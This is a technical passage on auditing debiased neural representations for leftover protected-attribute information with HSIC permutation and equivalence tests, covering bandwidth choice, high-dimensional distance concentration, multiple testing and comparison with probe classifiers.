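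Time series raise a similar problem, because neighbouring observations resemble each other. In *DOMIC*, Kang and Seo (2026) shuffle blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones, which brings the false-alarm rate close to its nominal level when the dependence is short-range. For hourly weather data, a calibration that accounted for the season lowered the rejection rate of a 5%-level test at random dates from 9.7% to 5.4%. Their guarantee requires choosing the shuffling scheme in advance, and they have not proved that it holds when the data determine the choice.

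Testing on the data used to fit the debiasing causes errors in the opposite direction. After LEACE, the linear-kernel HSIC on that data is zero with the real labels, but shuffling the labels nearly always produces a small difference in means and a positive HSIC. The p-value is 1 even if the method works badly on new people. A Gaussian kernel weakens this effect but does not remove it. Refitting LEACE after every shuffle doesn't solve the problem, because that tests whether the original representation was independent of A, which nobody believes. The audit therefore needs data from people who were not used to fit the debiasing.

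Auditors often want to test every layer of a network. With 24 layers and a 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71% if the tests were independent. Layers of the same network are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.0021. With 200 shuffles, however, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, so the test could not flag any layer, whatever it encoded. Reaching the corrected level requires at least 479 shuffles.

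A less wasteful method applies each shuffle to all layers at once, standardises the resulting HSIC values and records the largest. It then compares the largest standardised value from the real data with these maxima, which accounts for the correlation between layers. The exact guarantee still holds as long as the standardisation treats the real and shuffled data alike. Kang and Seo use a similar maximum to scan a time series for changes.

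### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, give a large-sample approximation for the unbiased HSIC estimate:

power ≈ Φ( √n·HSIC/σ − r/(√n·σ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and HSIC is the true population value. The estimate has standard deviation σ/√n across samples, and r/n is the rejection threshold. As n grows, the first term rises and the second shrinks, so power in large samples depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio HSIC/σ. Multiplying a kernel by a constant changes HSIC and σ by the same factor, so it doesn't affect power. Switching to a kernel that doubles HSIC but triples σ lowers the ratio and reduces power in large samples.

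If HSIC is 0.002, σ is 0.03 and r is 0.4, power is about 25% with 100 people, 75% with 400 and 95% with 1,000. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the formula closely matched the actual rejection rates even at moderate sample sizes.

A p-value above 0.05 therefore does not establish independence. An audit of 100 people would miss this dependence three times out of four, so a developer who wants to pass the audit has an incentive to supply a small sample. With a very large sample, however, the test rejects independence for almost every model, because a representation nearly always keeps some trace of A, even if the trace is too weak to matter.

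### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the groups differ by at least some margin θ, so an auditor needs evidence to conclude that they differ by less. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) develops such tests for MMD and leaves an HSIC version to future work. With two groups, however, HSIC is a rescaled MMD, so an auditor can use the MMD test directly.

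One version of the equivalence test treats the estimate of MMD² as normally distributed around its true value. This works poorly for small margins because the estimate is far from normally distributed when MMD is close to zero. In an experiment with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this version gave a result of equivalence too often when the distributions differed by more than the margin.

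The other version uses the bootstrap, which resamples people with replacement. For each group, it estimates how far the sample's average features might be from the population's. It adds these two distances, takes the value that the sum exceeds only 5% of the time, and adds that to the estimated MMD. If the total is below θ, the groups pass the equivalence test. This version controlled errors in Liu and Gandy's experiments but had less power.

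The test requires large samples. Suppose two groups have 200 people each and an average within-group similarity of 0.6. Each group's average features will typically be about 0.045 from the population's, so the allowance for sampling error is at least 0.09. Even if the groups are identical in the population, the standard MMD estimate will be around 0.06. The test could therefore rarely confirm a margin much below 0.16, which corresponds to an HSIC of about 0.003.

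The margin θ is hard to choose. Liu and Gandy suggest calculating the smallest margin that gives the test a desired power. That is practical, but the margin then grows as the sample shrinks. For an audit, it would be better to base θ on how much dependence is tolerable, as regulators sometimes do for clinical trials. Nobody has yet established what value of MMD or HSIC is tolerable for a learned representation.

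### How the bandwidth changes the result

A Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, so with unlimited data any bandwidth would detect any dependence. With 400 people, the bandwidth can determine whether the test detects a dependence. The table uses the same 400-person pattern throughout, in which Z² equals A.

| Bandwidth | HSIC | Average after shuffling | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
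| 1 | 0.044 | 0.00038 | 0.001 (999 shuffles) |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.000024 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0000093 | 0.0000062 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000016 | 0.5 |

Raising the bandwidth from 1 to 10 divides the HSIC of the real data by almost 5,000, but divides the average HSIC of the shuffled data by only about 60. At a large bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − d²/2σ², where d is the distance between two people. After centering, this is a linear kernel divided by σ², so the test mostly compares group means. The real groups have equal means here, but the means of shuffled groups differ slightly by chance, which produces HSIC values large enough to hide the real pattern. At a bandwidth of 10, the pattern would have to be repeated until the dataset had just over 1,000 people before the test rejected independence.

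A wide Gaussian kernel is a poor choice for auditing LEACE because it is most sensitive to the differences in means that LEACE has already removed.

Very small bandwidths fail for a different reason. If no two people have exactly the same representation, then as the bandwidth approaches zero, each person becomes similar only to themselves and K approaches the identity matrix. With that matrix, every split of the sample into two equal groups gives an HSIC of exactly 1/(2n). For 400 people that is 0.00125, whether the labels are real or shuffled, so the p-value is 1 and the test has no power. The four-value pattern in the table avoids this problem only because many people share exactly the same value, which hardly ever happens with learned representations.

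### Rules for setting the bandwidth

The usual rule, the median heuristic, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of people's representations, which is 1 in the running example. The bandwidth therefore adapts to the scale of Z. Because the rule uses no attribute labels, an auditor can apply it to the test data without invalidating the permutation test. The auditor still has to state whether the Gaussian formula has a factor of 2 in its denominator.

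The median reflects the overall spread of the data, which may have little to do with how the groups differ. In a representation of biographies, the largest distances are likely to be between occupations, while any remaining gender signal may consist of small shifts within each occupation. Xu and colleagues give the extreme example of two normal variables that are independent except that they share the same digit in the fifteenth decimal place. A test based on ordinary distances would need an impractically large number of samples to detect this dependence.

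Another rule sets the bandwidth to the square root of the number of coordinates. If the activations have 768 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, the typical distance between two people's activations is √1,536, or about 39. The median heuristic gives roughly that value, and the square-root rule gives about 28. These are close, but the square-root rule ignores the scale of the activations. It would still give 28 if they were ten times larger, so it makes sense only after standardising the coordinates.

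Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, compared the two rules when testing whether a set of images had been part of a network's training data. The test is meant to check methods for making a model forget such images. They split each set into random halves, calculated HSIC between the activations of the two halves, and compared the result with those from sets whose status they knew. They tried 20 bandwidths on several image classifiers. Very small bandwidths gave poor or unstable results. As the bandwidth increased, performance rose quickly to a plateau, then fell when the bandwidth was too large. The square-root rule generally gave a bandwidth in the good range and became their default, but it was not the best choice in their experiments with a diffusion model, which generates images.

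This supports trying more than one bandwidth, but it is weak evidence for using the square-root rule in fairness audits, because the task did not involve protected attributes. The method also pairs the two halves at random, so its HSIC values resemble the shuffled values in a permutation test, which depend mainly on how spread out the activations are. A bandwidth that works well for measuring spread may not work well for detecting dependence on a label.

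*Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (Larsen and Alexanderian, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure of the median heuristic. The paper uses HSIC to rank the inputs of a mathematical model by their influence on its output. In its simplest test, the output was a weighted sum of independent normal inputs with weights 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so the correct ranking was known. The median heuristic gave sensible rankings with 5 or 15 inputs. With 50 inputs and 5,000 samples, no input appeared to matter under one HSIC index, and all appeared to matter equally under another. Setting each input's squared bandwidth to the number of inputs times that input's variance restored the correct ranking and still worked with up to 500 inputs.

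Their method multiplies a separate kernel for each input. Each kernel includes an added constant, so a sample's similarity to itself grows exponentially with the number of inputs while other similarities stay near 1. They attribute the breakdown to rounding errors when a computer adds such unequal numbers. An ordinary Gaussian kernel on the whole vector always gives a self-similarity of 1, so a typical audit avoids this failure. The remedy is still relevant because, for standardised coordinates, multiplying ordinary Gaussian kernels with their bandwidths gives one Gaussian kernel with the square-root bandwidth. With either rule, the test still loses power in high dimensions, which is a separate problem.

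### Learning the kernel or combining several

An auditor can also choose the kernel by how well it detects dependence. Xu and colleagues split the data, use one part to find the kernel with the highest estimated signal-to-noise ratio, and run the permutation test on the other part. Without the split, the test would be biased toward finding dependence, because the kernel would have been chosen to fit the real labels and not the shuffled ones.

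The search can be limited to the bandwidth, or it can train a neural network f that transforms the data before a Gaussian kernel compares them:

k(z, z′) = (1 − ε)·κ(f(z), f(z′)) + ε·q(z, z′)

Here κ and q are Gaussian kernels and ε is a small weight. The second term ensures that the whole kernel is characteristic even if f discards information. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether the simulated firing of a rat's grid cells, which respond to its location, depended on the direction of its head. The learned transformation worked well, but optimising only the bandwidth did not. They concluded that no Gaussian kernel on the raw data suited the problem.

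Learning a kernel uses up part of the data, so fewer people remain for the test. When Xu and colleagues gave every method the same total amount of data, tests that used all of it beat some of the learned kernels on small datasets, but the learned kernels did better on large ones. Learning a kernel also makes using HSIC more like training a classifier, so the audit becomes less simple.

A simpler alternative is to mix a fixed list of kernels. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) describes a procedure that splits the sample independently of the values, chooses the kernel weights on the training part only, and then runs a permutation test with those weights on the rest.

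Aggregated tests avoid splitting the data. The procedure in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019) runs a test for each pair of bandwidths in a list and rejects independence if any of them rejects at a stricter, corrected level. The correction is the mildest that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. Because the tests share the same data and are correlated, this usually loses less power than dividing the level by the number of tests. In the 400-person example, with bandwidths of 1, 5, 10 and 20, the test at bandwidth 1 would reject easily even at the divided level of 0.0125.

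*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines several kernels to compare two groups and reports better power than single-kernel tests against a range of differences. *DUAL* (2025) learns a diverse set of kernels and combines their statistics. For a typical audit with a few thousand people, aggregating over a wide range of bandwidths seems the best starting point because it needs no training data and doesn't depend on guessing one bandwidth. It can't help if every kernel included is poorly suited to the data, as in the grid-cell experiment.

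### The kernel on the attribute

Choosing a kernel for a categorical attribute is simple if each category is coded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *MOKD* that any kernel based on the distance or inner product of such vectors takes only two values, one for people in the same category and one for people in different categories. Centering removes the part common to both values, leaving the same-group kernel times a constant. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 on these codes would therefore change the HSIC from 0.044 to 0.028 but leave the p-value the same.

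For a continuous attribute such as age, the bandwidth matters. If ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, the median distance between two people is about 15 years. A much larger bandwidth makes the kernel nearly linear, and the test could miss a representation that encodes the youngest and oldest people alike but differently from everyone in between. A very small bandwidth makes the kernel treat ages 40 and 41 as unrelated, so the test loses information about the order of ages. Dividing people into under and over 40 also loses information, because it hides all age differences within each group.

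If an audit of intersecting attributes adds a kernel for race to a kernel for sex, the resulting HSIC is the sum of the two separate values, and it cannot detect a representation that depends only on the combination of race and sex. For example, suppose two races are equally common, each has equal numbers of men and women, and Z is 1 for women of the first race and men of the second, and 0 for everyone else. Z is independent of race and independent of sex, so the summed HSIC is zero, even though knowing Z narrows a person's group from four possibilities to two.

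Multiplying the two kernels solves this. The product is 1 only if two people share both race and sex, so it treats each combination as its own category. But some combinations can contain few people, and small groups contribute very little to the total. Adding the separate kernels and the product together keeps all three sources of dependence in the test, and an auditor can report each part as well as the total.

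The joint independence test mentioned earlier is unsuitable here because it tests whether Z, race and sex are mutually independent. It could reject independence merely because race and sex are related in the sample, even if Z carries no information about either.

### Choosing a kernel in order to pass

An auditor who wants a model to pass can easily choose a bandwidth that hides the dependence. In the 400-person example, the representation reveals the attribute perfectly, yet a bandwidth of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.2 and an HSIC of 0.0000093. A reader who saw only these reassuring figures would not know that a bandwidth of 1 gives the opposite result. For real representations, with no repeated values, a tiny bandwidth would hide the dependence just as well.

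An equivalence test does not prevent this. At a bandwidth of 10, the MMD in the example is about 0.009, or only about 0.02 after allowing for sampling error. The two groups would therefore pass as equivalent under a margin of 0.16, which was strict for the earlier kernel. A margin is meaningful only for a particular kernel and data scale.

This manipulation can be unintentional. Someone might try ten bandwidths, find that a few give significant results and discard those as "unstable". Conversely, reporting only the smallest of ten p-values can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 40% if the tests are independent, and up to 50% in the worst case.

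Fixing the analysis plan before anyone calculates HSIC prevents this kind of selection. The plan has to specify the layer and token position, the evaluation sample, any rescaling of Z, the exact formulas of both kernels, the bandwidth or the rule for setting it, the unit to shuffle, the number of shuffles, the significance level, the correction for multiple tests and, for an equivalence test, the margin. The auditor can still adjust the result through any choice the plan leaves open.

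Specifying the test in advance has two limits. A developer who knows the exact kernel can train the model to minimise that particular HSIC, so it may be wise to lodge the plan with a third party until the model is final. The plan can also commit the auditor to a bad kernel. Running the same test on the representation before debiasing is a useful but insufficient check, because a test with a very wide kernel would detect the original difference in means and still miss everything that remains after LEACE. A stricter check is to add a known difference to the held-out representations while keeping the group means equal, for example by stretching one group's vectors away from their average by 10%. If the planned test cannot detect an added difference of the size that matters, passing it is only weak evidence of independence.

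## What happens with high-dimensional learned features

A kernel test relies on some pairs of people being more similar than others. When each person is represented by a vector with several hundred coordinates, these differences can be very small because most pairs are almost equally far apart, an effect called distance concentration.

### Distance concentration

Suppose Z has D independent coordinates, each normal with variance 1. The squared distance between two people's vectors is a sum of D squared differences, with a mean of 2D and a standard deviation of √(8D). The standard deviation divided by the mean is therefore √(2/D), which is 141% for one coordinate and 5% for 768, the length of the vectors in the standard version of BERT.

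With 768 coordinates, each point is about equally far from all the others. The typical distance is about 39, and 95% of pairs are between 37 and 41 apart. A Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth matches the typical distance gives those pairs similarities between 0.58 and 0.64.

### What the kernel still detects

For a two-valued attribute, HSIC is a rescaled MMD², which depends on the average similarity within each group and between the groups. Let m₁ and m₀ be the groups' mean vectors, and let V₁ and V₀ be their total variances, meaning the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The average squared distances are

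- 2V₁ within group 1,
- 2V₀ within group 0,
- V₁ + V₀ + ‖m₁ − m₀‖² between the groups.

Since squared distances hardly vary, each average similarity is close to the kernel's value at the average squared distance. Writing g(x) = exp(−x/2σ²),

MMD² ≈ g(2V₁) + g(2V₀) − 2g(V₁ + V₀ + ‖m₁ − m₀‖²)

If the groups have the same mean vector and total variance, this leading term is zero, however much their distributions differ in other ways. The true MMD² is still positive because the kernel is characteristic, but those other differences affect it only through the small variation of distances around their averages.

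For normal data with σ² equal to the typical squared distance, expanding the exponential one step further gives

MMD² ≈ e^(−½) · [ ‖m₁ − m₀‖²/σ² + (V₁ − V₀)²/4σ⁴ + ‖Σ₁ − Σ₀‖²/2σ⁴ ]

Here Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the groups' covariance matrices, and the last term sums the squared differences between their entries. With 768 coordinates, σ² is 1,536 and σ⁴ is about 2.4 million. A difference in correlations is therefore divided by a far larger number than a difference in means.

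### An example with 768 coordinates

Suppose the 768 coordinates form 384 pairs. Within each group, the pairs are independent and every coordinate is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation within each pair is +0.5 in group 1 and −0.5 in group 0. The group means are equal, so LEACE would leave this representation unchanged.

The two covariance matrices differ by 1 in two entries per pair, so ‖Σ₁ − Σ₀‖² is 768. That makes MMD² about 0.0001 and, with groups of equal size, HSIC about 0.000012. Yet the attribute is easy to recover. The best classifier multiplies the two members of each pair and adds up the 384 products. The sum averages +192 in one group and −192 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 22, so classifying by its sign is wrong in fewer than one in a trillion cases.

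Suppose instead that all the coordinates are independent and the groups differ only by a mean shift of half a standard deviation in one direction. ‖m₁ − m₀‖² is then 0.25, and HSIC is again about 0.000012, but the best classifier is right only about 60% of the time.

A third difference between the groups produces almost the same HSIC. If every coordinate has a variance of 1.025 in one group and 0.975 in the other, the total variances differ by 38.4, and the best classifier reaches about 69% accuracy.

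With 250 people per group, the unbiased estimate of MMD² has a standard deviation of about 0.00012 when the groups do not differ, which is more than the true value in any of these cases. The estimate is roughly normal in high dimensions. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, proved this for a standardised version as the dimension and the sample sizes grow together. The power at the 5% level is therefore about 20%:

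| Difference between the groups | HSIC | Best accuracy | Power | Power with half the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift of 0.5 in one direction | 0.000012 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% difference in every variance | 0.000012 | 69% | 20% | 90% |
| Correlations of +0.5 and −0.5 in 384 pairs | 0.000012 | almost 100% | 20% | 93% |

An auditor who used the typical distance as the bandwidth would miss the attribute four times out of five, even though it is perfectly readable. With that bandwidth, the auditor would need nearly 800 people per group to reach 80% power.

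In the last column, halving the bandwidth multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio for the variances and correlations by about four, but leaves the ratio for the mean shift unchanged. But when the bandwidth shrinks to about 2.4, a sixteenth of the typical distance, the test detects the correlated pairs no more often than it raises false alarms. The failure in this example is therefore partly due to the median heuristic, and a test that combines several bandwidths would avoid much of it.

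### How general the problem is

The most relevant theorems for a two-valued attribute are about comparing two groups. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, studied permutation tests based on MMD with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels as the number of coordinates grows and the sample size stays fixed or grows more slowly. The tests' power approaches 100% if the groups' squared mean differences or their variance differences, averaged over coordinates, do not shrink to zero.

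The test loses substantial power when the sums over coordinates of the squared mean differences and of the variance differences are both small compared with √(D/(n₁n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. If the sample also grows, but more slowly than the dimension, the test rejects no more often than its false-alarm rate. For 768 coordinates and 250 people per group, √(D/(n₁n₀)) is 0.11. The squared mean shift of 0.25 in the example is only about twice that, which is consistent with the low power.

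Similarly, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) finds that energy distance, the two-group counterpart of distance covariance, can detect only differences in means and total variances in high dimensions when it uses Euclidean distances. Switching from HSIC to distance covariance software therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Larger samples let the test detect more kinds of differences between groups. According to *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), an MMD test can detect differences only in the first two moments (means, variances and covariances) when the sample size is small compared with D^(3/2), where D is the number of coordinates. For 768 coordinates, D^(3/2) is about 21,000. The result describes growth rates, so this isn't an exact cut-off, but few audits have that many labelled people. If the groups differ only in skewness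 or in three-way patterns, a typical audit with a standard bandwidth would probably miss the difference.

Two well-known results about HSIC itself apply less directly. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* that as the dimensions of both variables grow, the HSIC estimate is approximately a constant times the sum of the squared sample covariances between their coordinates, which can detect only linear dependence. The theorem covers Gaussian and Laplacian kernels with the median heuristic, and it requires the coordinates to have bounded variances and not depend too strongly on one another.

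In their simulations, the first vector was standard normal and the second contained the squares of its coordinates, so the two were uncorrelated but perfectly dependent. With 60 observations and a Gaussian kernel, HSIC detected the dependence 99.8% of the time when each vector had five coordinates and 36% of the time when each had 30. Using a Laplacian kernel raised the detection rate with 30 coordinates to 78%.

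This theorem does not cover the usual audit, because a two-valued attribute does not have a growing dimension. It would be relevant if A were a long vector, such as an embedding of a person's stated ethnicity. The version for growing samples also needs the sample to be small. When each coordinate depends on only a few neighbours, the square of the sample size must be small compared with D. With 500 people, the square is 250,000, far more than 768.

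Han and Shen (2021), in *Generalized Kernel Distance Covariance in High Dimensions*, found that the choice of kernel may not matter. They let the sample size and both dimensions grow, and assumed that the two variables are jointly normal, with the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix bounded above and away from zero. The test's power then depends only on the sample size and the distance correlation, for a wide range of kernels and any bandwidth comparable to the typical distance. No test can detect substantially weaker dependence in the worst case.

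Under joint normality, however, all dependence is linear. The mean shift in the table follows the same pattern, with 20% power at either bandwidth, but the differences in variance and correlation do not. Han and Shen's simulations with uniform and heavy-tailed data agreed with their formula, but those data were also built from linear relationships. Han and Shen left general distributions as an open problem, so their result doesn't justify using only one bandwidth in an audit.

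By contrast, a larger bandwidth increased power in simulations by Yao, Zhang and Shao (2016), in *Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance*. They used the extension of HSIC to several variables to test whether the coordinates of a single vector are independent of one another. With 60 observations of 18 weakly correlated normal coordinates, the test had 7% power with the median heuristic and 30% with a bandwidth nine times larger. A test that summed the distance covariances of all pairs of coordinates had 78% power.

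In another case, the coordinates came in threes, with the third recording whether two coin flips matched. Every pair was independent, so the pairwise test rejected 5% of the time, its false-alarm rate. The HSIC test had a power of 66% with the median heuristic bandwidth, 71% with three times that bandwidth and 39% with nine times.

This version of HSIC multiplies one kernel per coordinate, and a product of many similarities shrinks quickly, which probably explains why wider kernels often helped. These results therefore do not mean that an audit with one kernel on the whole vector needs a wider bandwidth. They do confirm that the best bandwidth depends on the kind of dependence. (Some of the zero rejection rates that Yao and colleagues report for longer vectors are a software artefact, because the program returned the same value for every shuffle.)

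### Learned features are not independent coordinates

These theorems describe vectors with hundreds of nearly independent coordinates, but the coordinates of a learned representation are often strongly related because a network computes them all from the same input. Most of the variation may lie in a few directions, in which case distances vary much more than the number of coordinates suggests.

The assumptions in Zhu and colleagues make it possible to quantify this. Define the effective dimension as

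(sum of the variances)² / (sum of all squared entries of the covariance matrix)

For normally distributed data, the relative spread of squared distances is √(2/effective dimension). Independent coordinates with equal variances have an effective dimension of D, which gives the 5% spread mentioned earlier. If the effective dimension is 8, the spread is 50%, even if the vector has 768 coordinates. The approximation behind the leading term then no longer holds.

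Their simulations support the objection. With 30 coordinates, a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring coordinates of the first vector cut that vector's effective dimension from 30 to about 11 and raised the power from 36% to 92%. An auditor can estimate the effective dimension or plot the distances between people before deciding whether concentration is a concern.

But a low effective dimension can cause a different failure. Suppose one of the 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 50 and is unrelated to the attribute, while the others have a standard deviation of 1. The effective dimension is then only 1.7, so distances vary widely, but they mostly reflect that one coordinate. The median heuristic sets the bandwidth to about 62.

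If the group means instead differ by four standard deviations in one of the ordinary coordinates, a classifier that looks only at that coordinate is right 97.7% of the time. With 250 people per group, the HSIC test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time, because random variation in the dominant coordinate masks it. Without the dominant coordinate, the test would detect the difference almost every time.

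A dominant direction does not have to line up with a single coordinate. For example, a dominant direction in the occupation classifier might separate medical biographies from legal ones.

The theorems may not apply to a particular representation, but HSIC can still work poorly there. Distances barely vary if many directions contribute equally. If a few directions dominate, distances do vary, but the variation may be unrelated to the protected attribute.

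### Standardising the coordinates

The simplest remedy for dominant coordinates is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation across the whole sample. In the last example, the test would then detect the four-standard-deviation shift almost every time.

Standardising can also hide dependence. Suppose the mean of the dominant coordinate differs between the groups by half a standard deviation. On the raw vectors, the test would detect this in more than 99% of samples, because the distances mostly reflect that coordinate. After standardising, all 768 coordinates have equal weight, and the power drops to just under 20%.

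Whether raw or standardised features are more relevant depends partly on how the model uses the vector. If the next layer normalises its input or gives the large coordinate a small weight, raw distances exaggerate that coordinate's importance. If the next layer uses the raw values with similar weights, standardising understates its importance. An auditor who doesn't know how the next layer uses the vector could test both versions and correct for running two tests.

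Standardising does not reduce the influence of directions that are spread over many coordinates. If 300 coordinates all carry the same occupation signal, they still dominate the distances after each is scaled to a variance of 1.

### Whitening

Whitening, the rescaling step in LEACE, goes further and gives every direction the same variance. This removes dominant directions but raises the effective dimension to D, which makes distance concentration as severe as possible. Directions that contained little more than noise now affect distances as much as any other.

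Whitening also needs a lot of data. With 500 people and 768 coordinates, whitening the sample with its own covariance matrix makes every pair of people exactly the same distance apart. HSIC then has the same value for every shuffle, so the p-value is 1 whatever the representation contains. Even with somewhat more people than coordinates, most of the differences in distance disappear.

An auditor who wants to whiten should therefore estimate the covariance matrix from a separate, much larger sample. That sample doesn't need attribute labels, so it is easier to obtain. But whitening would not help with the 384 correlated pairs. The correlations of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel when the groups are combined, so the overall covariance matrix already has equal variances and no correlations.

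### Projecting to fewer dimensions

The auditor can also keep only some directions, such as the 50 with the largest variance, and can choose them without looking at the labels. This makes distances more informative about the directions that remain. It works well if the attribute affects those directions.

Reducing the dimension of the features may discard the information about the protected attribute that the audit is meant to detect. Debiasing methods remove the most obvious differences between groups, and what remains could easily lie in directions with little variance. In the example with 384 pairs, projecting onto 50 random directions lowers the test's power from 20% to about 8%, because few of the relationships within pairs survive. A passing result applies only to the directions that the auditor kept, but the model's next layer receives every direction.

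### Testing coordinates separately

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose calculating HSIC for each pair of coordinates, one from each variable, and adding up the results. For a two-valued attribute, this means one HSIC per coordinate of Z. Each calculation involves only one dimension, so distances do not concentrate. In the simulation with squared coordinates, the summed test had 100% power with 60 observations, compared with 36% for the ordinary test.

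It is less powerful against linear dependence. In one of their simulations with only ten observations, power with a Gaussian kernel fell from 82% to 46%. They describe the loss as fairly moderate overall, and it matters less in larger samples.

More seriously, it misses relationships between coordinates, like the exclusive-or pattern described earlier. In the example with 384 pairs, every coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, so every HSIC in the sum has a true value of zero, and a larger sample would not reveal the dependence. Zhu and Shao prove a similar limitation for distances that add up absolute differences coordinate by coordinate.

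The result of the coordinate-wise test also depends on the choice of axes. If the auditor replaces the two members of each pair with their sum and difference, both divided by √2, the new coordinates have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 in one group and 0.5 and 1.5 in the other. The test would then detect the dependence almost every time. The representation still contains the same information, and HSIC on the whole vector is unchanged because the distances between points are the same.

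*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* proposes a compromise that divides the coordinates into small groups and compares the distribution of each group. This detects dependence among coordinates in the same group, but the auditor has to know which ones belong together. If the auditor paired the 768 coordinates at random, the average number of true pairs matched would be only about 0.5. The paper suggests that distance and kernel measures may be inherently unable to capture every difference between high-dimensional distributions. Zhu and colleagues similarly conjecture that no test can detect all kinds of dependence as the dimensions grow while the sample size stays fixed.

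### Learning which features to compare

Learned kernels, which transform Z before comparing people, can also help when most coordinates are noise. Xu and colleagues added noise dimensions to two variables that depended on each other. With four dimensions, HSIC with the median heuristic reliably detected the dependence in a reasonably large sample. With 10 or 15, it was less reliable, and their learned kernel needed far fewer samples to detect the dependence.

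This approach suits the example with 384 pairs. An auditor could use half of the 500 people to search the 294,528 possible products of two coordinates for those whose averages differ between the groups. For the true pairs, the difference is 1 with a standard error of about 0.14, while the largest chance difference among the other pairs would be about 0.6. Most of the true pairs would therefore stand out, and the sum of their products would separate the groups almost perfectly in the other half of the people.

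This works because the search includes the right kind of feature. If the dependence involved three coordinates at a time, no product of two would reveal it, and there would be about 75 million products of three to check. A neural network can find patterns that nobody specified, but its training can fail, leaving the test with little power even when the dependence is strong. A non-significant result could therefore mean that the search covered the wrong features.

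A sensible first step is to run tests that need no training: HSIC on raw and standardised vectors over a wide range of bandwidths, and a coordinate-wise test. If these find nothing and there are enough labelled people, a learned kernel is worth trying on a separate split of the data. The tests must all share one false-alarm rate, so adding one that is unlikely to find anything new reduces the power of the others.

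## Low HSIC compared with what a classifier can recover

A probe is a classifier that an auditor trains to predict the protected attribute A from the representation Z. Elazar and Goldberg's second classifier, which recovered race after their adversary no longer could, was a probe. Debiasing papers report probe accuracy far more often than HSIC, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same representation.

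### HSIC as an untrained classifier

For two groups, HSIC is closely related to a simple classifier that assigns each person to the group they resemble more on average. The witness function measures that difference in resemblance and requires no fitting. It weights every person equally and each coordinate of Z by its share of the distances between people. Training a probe adjusts these weights to reduce errors, so the probe can rely on one informative coordinate and ignore the other 767.

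To train a classifier, however, the auditor has to choose an architecture, reserve part of the sample for training and rely on the optimisation working. An HSIC test with a fixed kernel uses the whole sample for testing and has a known false-alarm rate.

A large HSIC guarantees that a good classifier exists. Suppose the groups are equally large, and let t be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of representations. The best possible classifier is then right with probability ½ + t/2. It is also possible to pair people across the groups so that a share 1 − t of the pairs have identical representations. In the other pairs, the Gaussian feature vectors are at most √2 apart, because similarity is never negative. MMD is therefore at most √2·t. For equal groups HSIC is MMD²/8, so

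best accuracy ≥ ½ + √HSIC

In the four-person example, HSIC is 0.044, which guarantees an accuracy of 71%. The true figure is 100%.

HSIC gives a lower limit on the best classifier's accuracy, but no upper limit. The three 768-coordinate examples in the previous section had the same HSIC, which guarantees an accuracy of only 50.3%, yet their best classifiers ranged from 60% to almost 100%. A probe's accuracy on new people is also only a lower limit, because a better probe may exist. Either method can establish dependence, but neither can rule it out.

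### Dependence that only one of them finds

A single dominant coordinate can make HSIC miss an attribute that a classifier easily recovers. In the earlier example with one such coordinate and 500 people, the HSIC test detected a difference of four standard deviations in another coordinate only about 15% of the time. A decision tree with a single split, trained on the same 500 people, would almost always choose the informative coordinate. Splitting on it classifies about 98% of people correctly, while the best split on any other coordinate would reach only about 59%, by chance.

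In the experiments in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, probes and HSIC tests sometimes disagree, in both directions. The experiments used two sets of tweets with race labels inferred from dialect, one for predicting sentiment and one for predicting whether the tweet mentions another user. After erasing race from BERT's representations, the researchers trained three kinds of probe and ran HSIC permutation tests on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets. The probes and the tests may have used different training runs.

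| Tweets | Majority guess | Probe accuracy for race | HSIC rejections, 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | 50.1% | 52.9–57.3% | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | 63.1% | 62.4–64.1% | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the mention tweets, a nearest-neighbour probe was right 57.3% of the time, so race was still partly readable, but none of the HSIC tests on 1,000 tweets detected it. The probe had a separate training set, whereas each test used only its own sample. For the sentiment tweets, no probe beat the majority guess by more than one point, yet half of the HSIC tests on 5,000 tweets rejected independence, compared with the one in 20 or so that would do so by chance.

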